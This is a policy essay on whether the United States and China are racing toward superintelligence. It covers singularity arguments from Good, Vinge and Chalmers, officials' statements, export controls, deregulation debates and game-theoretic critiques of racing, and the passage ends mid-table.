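# The race toward superintelligence in war, surveillance and administration: how great-power rivalry drives it and the arguments against it

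## The singularity, the rivals and the three uses of AI

The governments of the major powers treat leadership in artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of national strength, and some officials, especially in the United States, say that the leading country will dominate the rest. When reporters asked President Donald Trump in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he replied that "whoever wins AI wins" (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026). Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had called for a slowdown the day before.

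Critics answer that a contest on those terms ends badly for all sides. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes two dangers known from older arms races. The United States could lose the race it helped to start, and the race could cause a war, because states that fear a shift in the balance of power are quick to attack. The paper presents a third danger as new, that people could lose control of the machines, in which case it would hardly matter who had built them. Other critics call the race apocalyptic. The philosopher Yuk Hui, replying in 2019 to the former US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, linked that charge to the fate of the Enlightenment, the eighteenth-century movement for reason, science and freedom from unexamined authority.

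Both camps use the word "AI" for a hypothetical machine that outthinks every human and for the software that armies, police forces and welfare offices already run. Much of the confusion in the dispute comes from switching between these two meanings.

### Superintelligence and the singularity

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human across almost all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a superintelligent machine might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

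AGI would lead to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that capability rises very fast. The idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; many writers date it to 1965) opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

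The technological singularity is the supposed point after which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and nobody can foresee the future. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the term this meaning. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he defined it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the term with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*.

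People have used the term loosely ever since. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) takes Good's intelligence explosion as the core sense and separates it from the vaguer idea that fast technological change has unpredictable results. He also describes a very strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity within a finite time. For speed, the arithmetic is simple. If machines at human level need two years to design processors twice as fast as their own, then at double speed they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers grants that physics forbids this, but he thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limit.

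Vinge had already tied the singularity to rivalry. He argued that progress would continue even if every government were in deadly fear of the singularity, because each advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that a law against it merely ensures that somebody else gets there first. He also expected competition to weaken safety, because rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would leave it weaker than an unrestricted one, and rivals would favour the unrestricted one. Vinge offered little evidence, beyond the size of the advantages, that states and companies would behave this way. He kept a condition that Chalmers's quotation of Good leaves out. Good had written that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

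### Chalmers's argument, step by step

Chalmers works with three labels. AI, in his usage, is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, his label for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. Before long there will be AI.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
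3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line of the argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent beings, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a deliberate decision to stop. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades.

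Chalmers gives two arguments for step 1. First, the brain is a machine, and a close enough simulation of it would behave as intelligently as the original. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. Philosophers such as John Searle object that a simulated brain might lack a mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by considering only behaviour, since a machine that acts superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

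Step 2 depends on how people get to AI. If they use what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that is easy to improve, then improving it yields AI+. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible. Simulating a brain more exactly also stops helping beyond a certain point. Machine learning, the method behind today's leading systems, looks much more promising because researchers can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer.

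Step 3 is a precise version of Good's reasoning. Let AI₁ be the first machine more intelligent than any person, AI₀ its creator, and δ the gap in intelligence between them. If each machine AIₙ can build a machine AIₙ₊₁ that surpasses it by at least δ, intelligence keeps climbing and, after enough steps, reaches AI++. The argument assumes that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis, and he thinks it is perhaps the most promising target for opponents. Suppose that a gain of 10 per cent in one generation allows only 5 per cent in the next and 2.5 per cent in the one after. If the gains keep halving for ever, they compound to a total of about 21 per cent, which is useful but far short of an explosion.

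Programming skill might well be self-improving, since a better programmer can write a better programmer. The ability to make weapons or take over the world is not obviously self-improving, and Chalmers expects such abilities to grow explosively only to the extent that they correlate with one that is. A government that hopes for a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals, is relying on that correlation.

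Chalmers's argument allows for defeaters, so a collective decision to stop would end the process, a possibility Vinge had ruled out. Whether rival states could make such a decision and keep to it is a political question that the four steps don't settle.

### What the leading systems do in late 2026

In 2010 Chalmers wrote that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. Since then deep learning, a method that improves with more data and computing power, has taken over the field. The leading systems of late 2026 answer questions in plain language on almost any subject and also work as coding agents, programs that write, run and correct software in pursuit of a goal. Rendall and colleagues report that coding agents now play a crucial part in building AI itself, arguably an early stage of Good's loop. *November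 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill under revision in Congress that would make companies disclose and audit cases in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Experts disagree about how far AI has advanced. A few maintain that AGI has already arrived. The 2,778 experts who answered a 2023 survey gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, though estimates of the time remaining have shortened quickly in recent years. Nothing in this evidence amounts to superintelligence. The systems remain uneven, adversaries can manipulate them with cleverly written inputs, and the tests used to measure them are often imprecise.

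### Targets, faces and benefit claims

In war, AI helps to choose targets. Software searches hours of drone video for objects that resemble rocket launchers and adds their positions to a list from which an officer picks what to strike. In surveillance, a camera at a railway station films passers-by, a program compares each face with the photographs on a police watch list, and a constable gets an alert when a face resembles one of the photographs. Administrative AI is AI that public bodies use to make or prepare decisions on benefits, taxes, permits, migration, rules and staff. A welfare office might use a program to score every housing benefit claim for its chance of fraud, send claims with high scores to an investigator and pay the rest.

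Each of these programs only has to do one task. A face-matching program cannot plan a campaign or design a chip, and improving it brings nobody closer to AI+. So a contest over superintelligence does not by itself explain why a police force buys cameras. The force may want to catch more burglars, a welfare office may want to save money, and sometimes a vendor has made a good sales pitch. Anyone who claims that great-power rivalry drives such deployments has to show the link. For example, legislators might have approved money to beat China that was then spent on targeting software, or ministers might have dropped a limit on face recognition because they feared falling behind.

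Some companies competing to build the most advanced AI also supply general-purpose models to the civil service. On 29 September 2026 Trump opened America.gov, a portal where people can ask about federal services in plain language. It runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, and the administration expected to add passport renewal and enrolment in Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, later in the year. Answering questions about Medicare is a much more limited use of AI than deciding who gets it.

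### What officials have said since 2017

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a national AI plan in July 2017 that aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. That September, President Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. He added that nobody should have a monopoly on it.

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall et al.). The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, has the phrase *Winning the Race* in its title and also calls for faster adoption of AI in federal agencies and the armed forces. One official document therefore covers both the race and two of the three uses of AI, administration and war.

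Trump's own statements were most frequent in September 2026. On the 22nd he told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States led China "by a lot" and rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Republic World reported in *'Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence'*. In a longer extract in RedState's *Trump: Globalists Will Never Control 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), he conceded that "we have to be careful" and promised that the Department of Justice would watch the technology closely. Days later the White House announced a dialogue with China on the technology's risks and benefits, with a channel for serious incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, then summed up a White House meeting with technology executives by calling American leadership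 in AI "the most important thing for national security", as quoted in The Tribune's *Inaugurating the era of Super Intelligence*. On 4 October Trump put Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", whose members include the Vice President and the Treasury Secretary, as Carter reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). A race requires at least two parties pursuing the same goal, however, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is yet determined to race to superintelligence.

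The term "Super Intelligence" can now mislead readers. Trump had told the United Nations that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", and on 29 September he signed an order requiring federal agencies to call it "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead. The phrase was already a term of art, as Croxton (2026) noted in *'Super Intelligence'*. But the order gives SI the same scope that "artificial intelligence" already had in federal law, as shown by the full text in the Hindustan Times's *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* cites the statute, which covers any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" in pursuit of objectives that people have set.

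The order changes no statute and places no duty on private parties, as the law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026). It requires the President's science adviser to propose a new legal definition within 60 days, but only Congress could enact one. Trump has talked as though the order did more. In October he posted that the White House regards people who keep saying "artificial intelligence" as "THE ENEMY". In late November he wrote that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the new term mandatory, as the Russian state agency Sputnik reported in *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026).

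Under the existing definition, the program that scores claims for housing benefit already counts as "Super Intelligence". An American official who boasts of a lead in SI may therefore mean something that Good or Chalmers would not call superintelligence. The commission's 2024 recommendation stands out among official statements since 2017 because it names AGI as the technology to acquire.

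## Is there a race, and what is its goal?

American officials use "race" and "arms race" as if they meant the same thing. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* plays clips of two of them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China is second in AI and "trailing substantially", and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", but neither explains what losing would mean.

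### Four tests

Two carmakers that sell to the same drivers compete with each other, yet both can prosper for decades, and no day comes on which one of them has won. A race is narrower than that. It has to pass four tests:

- Two or more parties take part.
- They pursue the same goal.
- Each knows that the other pursues it.
- Each expects whoever arrives first to win a prize and keep it from the loser.

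In an arms race, states build up weapons unusually fast in response to one another. This can happen without a finish line. When Britain and Germany competed to build battleships before 1914, no agreed number of ships would have ended the contest. So even if AI development has no finish line, which counts against calling it a race, it could still be an arms race.

Moving fast doesn't make something a race either. *AI as a Trojan horse race*, on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, imagines chess champions playing hard in a hall where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but the incentives are not those of a chess tournament, and anyone who wants a prize has the wrong strategy. AI developers could be making the same mistake. The fourth test therefore covers only what the parties expect to win, not whether they are right or whether racing is wise.

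### Do Washington and Beijing both want superintelligence first?

Superintelligence is the goal with the most obvious prize, dominance over every rival. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief in this prize the dominance doctrine. On this view, there will be an intelligence explosion in which the best system improves fastest, so even a small lead keeps growing. The leader turns its lead into new weapons and defences, and can eventually disable any rival's forces with little damage to itself. It then shuts down every other AI programme, by threat or by force. The doctrine assumes that the leader stays in control of its own machines.

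Sceptics doubt that a small lead would grow in this way. A commentary from the Lowy Institute argues that if American laboratories reach superintelligence, Chinese ones will probably be close behind, and notes that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that the race can be lost at a single point only if AI passes some threshold and then improves itself without limit, almost overnight. A government that expects slower progress has much less to fear from coming second.

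The American government came fairly close to accepting the doctrine under President Joe Biden. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how, after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, key officials came to believe that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every private conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China".

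The Trump administration still calls AI competition a race but has not agreed on its goal. Its AI adviser Sriram Krishnan has dismissed talk of AGI arriving soon as a harmful distraction that events have all but disproved. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined victory as a world that runs on American chips and software instead of China's. A government can pursue that market-share target without believing in superintelligence.

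The Chinese government's planning documents give little sign that it shares the goal of building superintelligence. The AI Plus initiative, which Transformer calls the country's most comprehensive blueprint for AI, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, most urgently to lift the economy and cope with an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions AGI but commits China only to "explore development paths" for it. The National Development and Reform Commission, the top economic planning body, has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide use more than superhuman power.

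A government that was racing might well keep quiet about it, so what it does matters more than the words it uses. The leading approach to AGI needs enormous computing power in one place, and Beijing has made no concerted move to centralize its computing. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country shows the level of secrecy and technology control that marked the nuclear arms race.

Some evidence does suggest a race. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an NBC News report of October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues list the Chinese technology company Alibaba among the firms that explicitly aim for it. They also note a Chinese announcement of 1 trillion yuan for AI and robotics, and reports that China had warned its leading AI figures not to travel to the United States. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that China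 is ahead in spreading AI through society but denies that China has played down AGI. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) treats a race between the United States and China as a fact and predicts that it will intensify.

Most of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Alibaba is a company, and its ambitions are little evidence of the state's. Money for "AI and robotics" fits a plan to automate factories at least as well as a rush to build superintelligence. The travel warning does suggest that Beijing regards its AI experts as a strategic asset, but it could do so for many reasons besides superintelligence. CSET's objection is the most serious, because a state can spread today's AI through its factories and pursue AGI at the same time. The planning documents show Beijing's first priority, but they can't rule out a separate AGI programme.

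Mutual awareness of a race is therefore uneven. Many Americans are confident that China is racing to superintelligence, but the evidence is thin. The Chinese can be much surer that the United States is racing, since its AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance. On the public record, the two governments are rivals in AI but not clearly in a race to superintelligence, though that could change quickly.

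### Selling chips to the other runner

Export policy is useful evidence of what Washington wants, because it costs money. China's AI developers lack advanced chips more than anything else. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to these chips and to the equipment for making them. A government would do this if it feared that its rival might reach AGI first.

The Trump administration has repeatedly loosened those controls, including by allowing Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, to ship its powerful H200 chip to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

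The sales make more sense if the goal is commercial. Nvidia says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world", and Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to be driven to make its own. Phenomenal World (2025) describes the new priority as exporting the whole American "stack" of chips, data storage and AI models. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes a country preparing for a war fought with AI, which closely guards its best technology, from one seeking economic supremacy, which behaves more as if it were racing to secure oil.

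The H200 decision doesn't settle whether Washington is racing. A government in a race might still sell some good chips because it is confident in its lead, or because it gave in to a company's lobbying against its own strategy. But anyone who claims that Washington puts reaching superintelligence before everything else has to explain why it sells chips, the main input, to its only serious rival.

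### The companies

The leading AI companies come much closer to passing all four tests. Several say they are building AGI or superintelligence. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that the company is turning its aim to "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". Meta has set up a laboratory to build it, and Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, is working on nothing else. Each company knows what the others are doing because they announce it and hire one another's staff.

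At least one AI company has also told investors that the winner would stay ahead. A pitch deck from Anthropic, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". The line is good evidence of what the company wanted people to expect, but poor evidence about the future, because investors like to hear such predictions. In late 2026, several companies are still competing for the lead.

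Chinese firms are in this contest with far less money than their American rivals. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, including its stock-market flotation, whereas Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Transformer, says that Chinese developers compete on other things, such as efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk and governance, concludes that the race to AGI is mostly among American companies. His op-ed, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

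### Military AI

Armed forces in both countries want AI, and each side knows that the other does. Alexandr Wang, then head of the defence contractor Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that the country that best integrates new technology into war-fighting "wins". But an army never finishes integrating technology. An essay on Lawfare, a site on law and national security, describes military AI as an accumulation of dangerous capabilities with no fixed end, and adds that knowledge in the field leaks to rivals, who copy it quickly. Military AI is therefore not a prize that the winner keeps.

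The defence analyst Paul Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military competition in AI is not an arms race. Scholars usually reserve that term for an abnormally fast, mutual military build-up between rivals, and Scharre argued that spending on military AI was too small a part of defence budgets to qualify. AI is also a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a battleship, so an army that adopts it is not necessarily stockpiling weapons. He still thought the competition was dangerous, partly because commanders who believe they are in an arms race may test systems too little and field unsafe ones.

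The Pentagon's request for AI has since risen from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. That is fast growth, about 31 per cent a year, but $1.8 billion is only about 0.2 per cent of a defence budget of more than $800 billion, so Scharre's point about scale still held, at least up to 2024. Including money under other headings, such as drones, would raise the share. Figures from one country can't establish an arms race, because the definition requires each side to be responding to the other.

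### Adoption across the economy

China's stated goal is to get AI into factories, hospitals and, under its AI Plus initiative, public offices. The American AI Action Plan also calls for wide adoption. Both governments know that these goals overlap, and either country can achieve them without taking anything from the other. For example, American hospitals are no worse off if Chinese steelworks become more efficient.

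Exports are different because an early sale does shut out the competitor to some extent. A country that builds its data centres around American chips and software will find it costly to switch to Chinese ones later. The contest for exports is the one Sacks described, and it resembles a series of small races for customers more than one big race. The United States tends to define the competition as a race to AGI, and Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, suggests that whether the country leads may depend on that definition. The contrast between one race and several also appears in the title of Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*.

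### Who built the story of a US–China race?

Ó hÉigeartaigh states his view most fully in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which circulated as a manuscript in May 2025 and appeared as a book chapter in 2026. He writes that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win" (quoted by Amadori and colleagues). He describes the claim that China is racing to superintelligence in order to dominate the world as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

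He objects that Americans describe Chinese policy in terms the Chinese themselves seldom use, and that many of those who do so stand to gain from investment or lighter regulation. He doesn't deny that the two countries are rivals or that superintelligence is possible, and he grants that AI might one day let the leader keep its advantage permanently.

*When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how the technology industry spread the story of a race. Much of the material is in the companion article in *Transformer*, which draws on advertisements, essays, testimony to Congress, lobbying papers, government contracts and the careers of officials.

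The history begins in 2017, when China published its national AI plan. According to the New Yorker, Altman warned American intelligence officials that year of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified before the Senate after a scandal over the company's handling of personal data. He warned that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

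Then the policy requests grew. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, asked for tighter export controls and a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. OpenAI's 2025 submission to the government mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told the magazine that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

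This is good evidence that the story was useful to the people telling it, but weaker evidence that they caused the policies. Palantir and Scale AI warned Congress about China and won large defence contracts, but the Pentagon might have bought their software anyway. Anthropic and Nvidia both appealed to the contest with China, though Anthropic asked for tight controls on chip exports and Nvidia asked for loose ones. A claim can also be true even if somebody profits from it. Whether the race is a fiction depends on what China is doing, and China's planning documents and its failure to centralize computing are better evidence of that than American advertisements.

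Funding doesn't distinguish the two camps either. Transformer's main funder is the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which also funded RAND and CSET, two of the institutions the article describes as shaping Biden's policy.

Ó hÉigeartaigh used to put the point less strongly. In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), he and the philosopher Stephen Cave wrote that the rhetoric of a race also reflected real shifts in strategy, including China's announcement of its ambitions. They distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking about one.

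### How a false belief can come true

Talk of a race is dangerous because it can start one. Suppose that two countries would each most like both to hold back, an outcome worth 4 to each. Racing alone is worth 3, because the country that races gets ahead but builds something unsafe in its hurry. If both race, each gets 2, and a country that holds back while the other races gets 0, so a country that expects the other to race does better by racing too.

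Whether a country should race now depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to be racing. If it puts the chance at 20 per cent, holding back is worth 3.2 on average and racing 2.8, so it holds back. At 50 per cent, holding back is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so it races. Racing becomes the better choice when the chance rises above one in three. Once the country races, its rival gets 2 from racing and 0 from holding back, so the country's mistaken belief leads a rival that was not racing to start.

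The numbers are invented, but analysts describe a similar process in real events. It is a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another less safe, so both arm. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which the United States tightens its technology controls to protect its lead, and a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly even in the Taiwan Strait. Phenomenal World considers the chip controls at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

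Talk of a race also changes who wins arguments inside a country. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out in the summer of 2025, and a Chinese participant pointed out that its opening line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) warns that the framing's accuracy matters less than its ability to fulfil itself, as reported in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

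All this assumes that each side would rather hold back together than win alone. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, a country would race whatever it believed about the other, so correcting its beliefs would not stop it. Advocates of racing usually think China has this preference. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* says their most common claim is that China would race whatever the United States did. China's published priorities don't support that claim, though priorities can change once a prize looks close.

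### The race as an argument against rules

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. Congress didn't enact the ban, but Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, sees it as the high point of what he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Opponents had used the same argument in 2024 against California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to safety-test powerful models before releasing them. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

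Scharre and others had already disputed the arms-race idea itself. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, grants the rivalry and asks whether deregulation would help to win it. He says that it would only if three assumptions held:

1. **A durable lead.** The speed gained by deregulating must produce an advantage that lasts. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months.
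2. **Low drag.** By this Abiri means that removing rules must speed up innovation. He answers that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty.
3. **A net strategic benefit.** The extra speed must add more to national security than the lost oversight takes away. Abiri thinks that it takes away more at every stage, through cyberattacks and machine-made disinformation at first, then help for makers of biological weapons, and finally AGI that nobody can control.

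The deregulation is "mutually assured" because each country cites the other's speed as a reason to drop its own safeguards, which leaves both more vulnerable. Abiri argues that the idea of a race persists because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* likewise calls the arms-race framing a critical asset for American AI firms because it wins them government patronage.

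The best reply starts from Abiri's own evidence. If AI capabilities spread between countries within months, American rules can't keep dangerous ones away from Americans for long. Chinese developers publish models that anyone can download, and the Lowy Institute commentary notes that some American technology companies already use them. A terrorist could use one too. The United States would bear the full burden of its rules and get only part of the protection. Those who expect a sudden take-off add that a lead of a few months might be decisive, so a shrinking gap would be a reason to hurry. Much of the research Abiri cites on regulation and innovation also concerns environmental rules, which may be a poor guide to software that changes every few months.

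That reply works better against some rules than others. Requiring tests of American models does nothing about Chinese ones. But Abiri's safeguards also include screening orders for synthetic DNA, and a laboratory that checks its orders can stop a dangerous one regardless of which country's AI helped design the DNA.

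## The argument for racing, premise by premise

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay from June 2024. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" (quoted in Amadori and colleagues) and wrote that in the race to build it "the free world's very survival will be at stake". According to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), the essay has reportedly had influence in Washington. Official documents tend to share its conclusion without setting out the reasoning. The AI Action Plan calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win, and the commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI took much the same view.

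Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. The first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive advantage over all others.
2. A hostile rival will pursue superintelligence whatever the United States does.
3. Racing makes an American victory likelier.
4. A lead gives the United States time to make its systems safe.
5. Losing to the rival would be worse than the extra danger that racing brings.

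If all five premises are true, the United States should race. The argument doesn't assume that AI is safe. Aschenbrenner wanted an American lead partly because he worried about losing control of superintelligence. The argument also doesn't assume that America deserves to win, since a selfish government could accept every premise. The conclusion that the United States *morally* ought to race requires a further premise, that an American victory would be much better for the world than a Chinese one.

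Some critics begin by accepting the argument's assumptions. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know it, then argue that these same assumptions make a race catastrophically dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin the same way but then question the assumptions. They also wrote the later paper with Rendall on the dangers of being overtaken, starting a war and losing control, so the agreement between their two papers is not independent confirmation.

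### Would the winner dominate a nuclear power?

In Katzke and Futerman's example of nuclear deterrence, the United States might well win an all-out war with China but would not risk the destruction of a major American city to do so. A country with superintelligence would therefore have a decisive advantage over a nuclear power, and be able to impose its will, only if it could neutralize that power's nuclear weapons.

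Aschenbrenner expected an advantage that was "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Better sensors would guide missile defences, he thought, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* raises the possibility of a "wonder weapon" that would get past cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems.

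The political scientist James Fearon disagrees. In his chapter of RAND's collection on the AGI race, he argues that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. A threatened state can take countermeasures that he thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Brilliant ideas also have to go through procurement and production before they become weapons. He still expects that AGI could put weapons of mass destruction into many more hands and damage social cohesion.

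A simple calculation supports Fearon's case. Suppose a country fires 500 warheads, and a superintelligent defence has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance that it stops all 500 is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 per cent. That chance rises to about 61 per cent if the defence is 99.9 per cent reliable, and to about 95 per cent if it is 99.99 per cent reliable. No president could test the defence against a real attack before relying on it.

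These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that each warhead fails independently. A wonder weapon would be alarming because it might make them all fail together, for instance if one cyberattack shut down the command system. Fearon's conclusion therefore depends on whether nuclear arsenals have such a shared weakness, and nobody knows whether a superintelligence would find one.

Rendall and colleagues think Fearon is too quick to dismiss superintelligence on the grounds that it is hard to conceive of. They reply that viruses were also hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. People who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair reply to anyone who says such disarmament is impossible, but it doesn't justify betting a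 country's safety on it, as advocates of racing want to do. Rendall and colleagues also have a more practical worry, that fear of a disarming strike might make states quick to use their weapons in a crisis, even if no such strike were possible.

A winner would also need a big enough lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI capability as a series of levels. Advocates of racing seem to assume that a country at some level, say 30, would dominate every country below it, including a rival at level 29. But perhaps level 30 gives dominance only over a rival at level 15. Several things keep rivals close together. Further progress at the frontier may cost more and more, while followers can train their systems on the answers of a leader's model or steal the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who argue from the history of earlier general-purpose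 technologies that AI is unlikely to lead to military dominance quickly. Wars still use up large numbers of drones and other weapons, which have to be manufactured.

Aschenbrenner answers that during an intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because a few months could separate human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones. Katzke and Futerman agree that a decisive advantage would almost have to arrive this way, since gradual progress would give other states time to keep up or interfere. But people are also most likely to lose control during an abrupt leap, because methods that worked on last month's system may fail on one that is many times more capable, and nobody has time to invent new ones. A faster explosion therefore strengthens the argument that a lead would bring dominance, but it also makes any government less likely to keep the control over its systems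 that dominance requires.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the security dilemma

China's public plans give little sign of a race to superintelligence. An advocate of racing can answer that the plans don't matter, because the incentives will eventually force China to join.

The usual model for this is the prisoner's dilemma, which RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) traces to work done there in the 1950s. Two arrested partners in crime can each stay silent or betray the other in the hope of going free. Betrayal brings each a shorter sentence whatever the other does, so both betray, and both serve longer than if they had stayed silent. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the corresponding argument about AI, which is that we would like to stop, but if we don't build it, they will, and that would be worse.

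States can sometimes escape a security dilemma. Two states may each prefer that neither arms, but arm anyway because they can't tell whether the other is preparing to attack. If one shows convincingly that it isn't, the other can relax. In a true prisoner's dilemma such evidence doesn't help, because a prisoner does best by betraying a partner who is certain to stay silent.

Katzke and Futerman think the contest over superintelligence is a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt. Each side would rather hold back than race, if the other holds back too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same conclusion by starting with the payoffs that advocates of racing assume and changing one number at a time. The table gives the value of each outcome to one country, and the payoffs are symmetric for the other.

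| Version of the game | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone | Its best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
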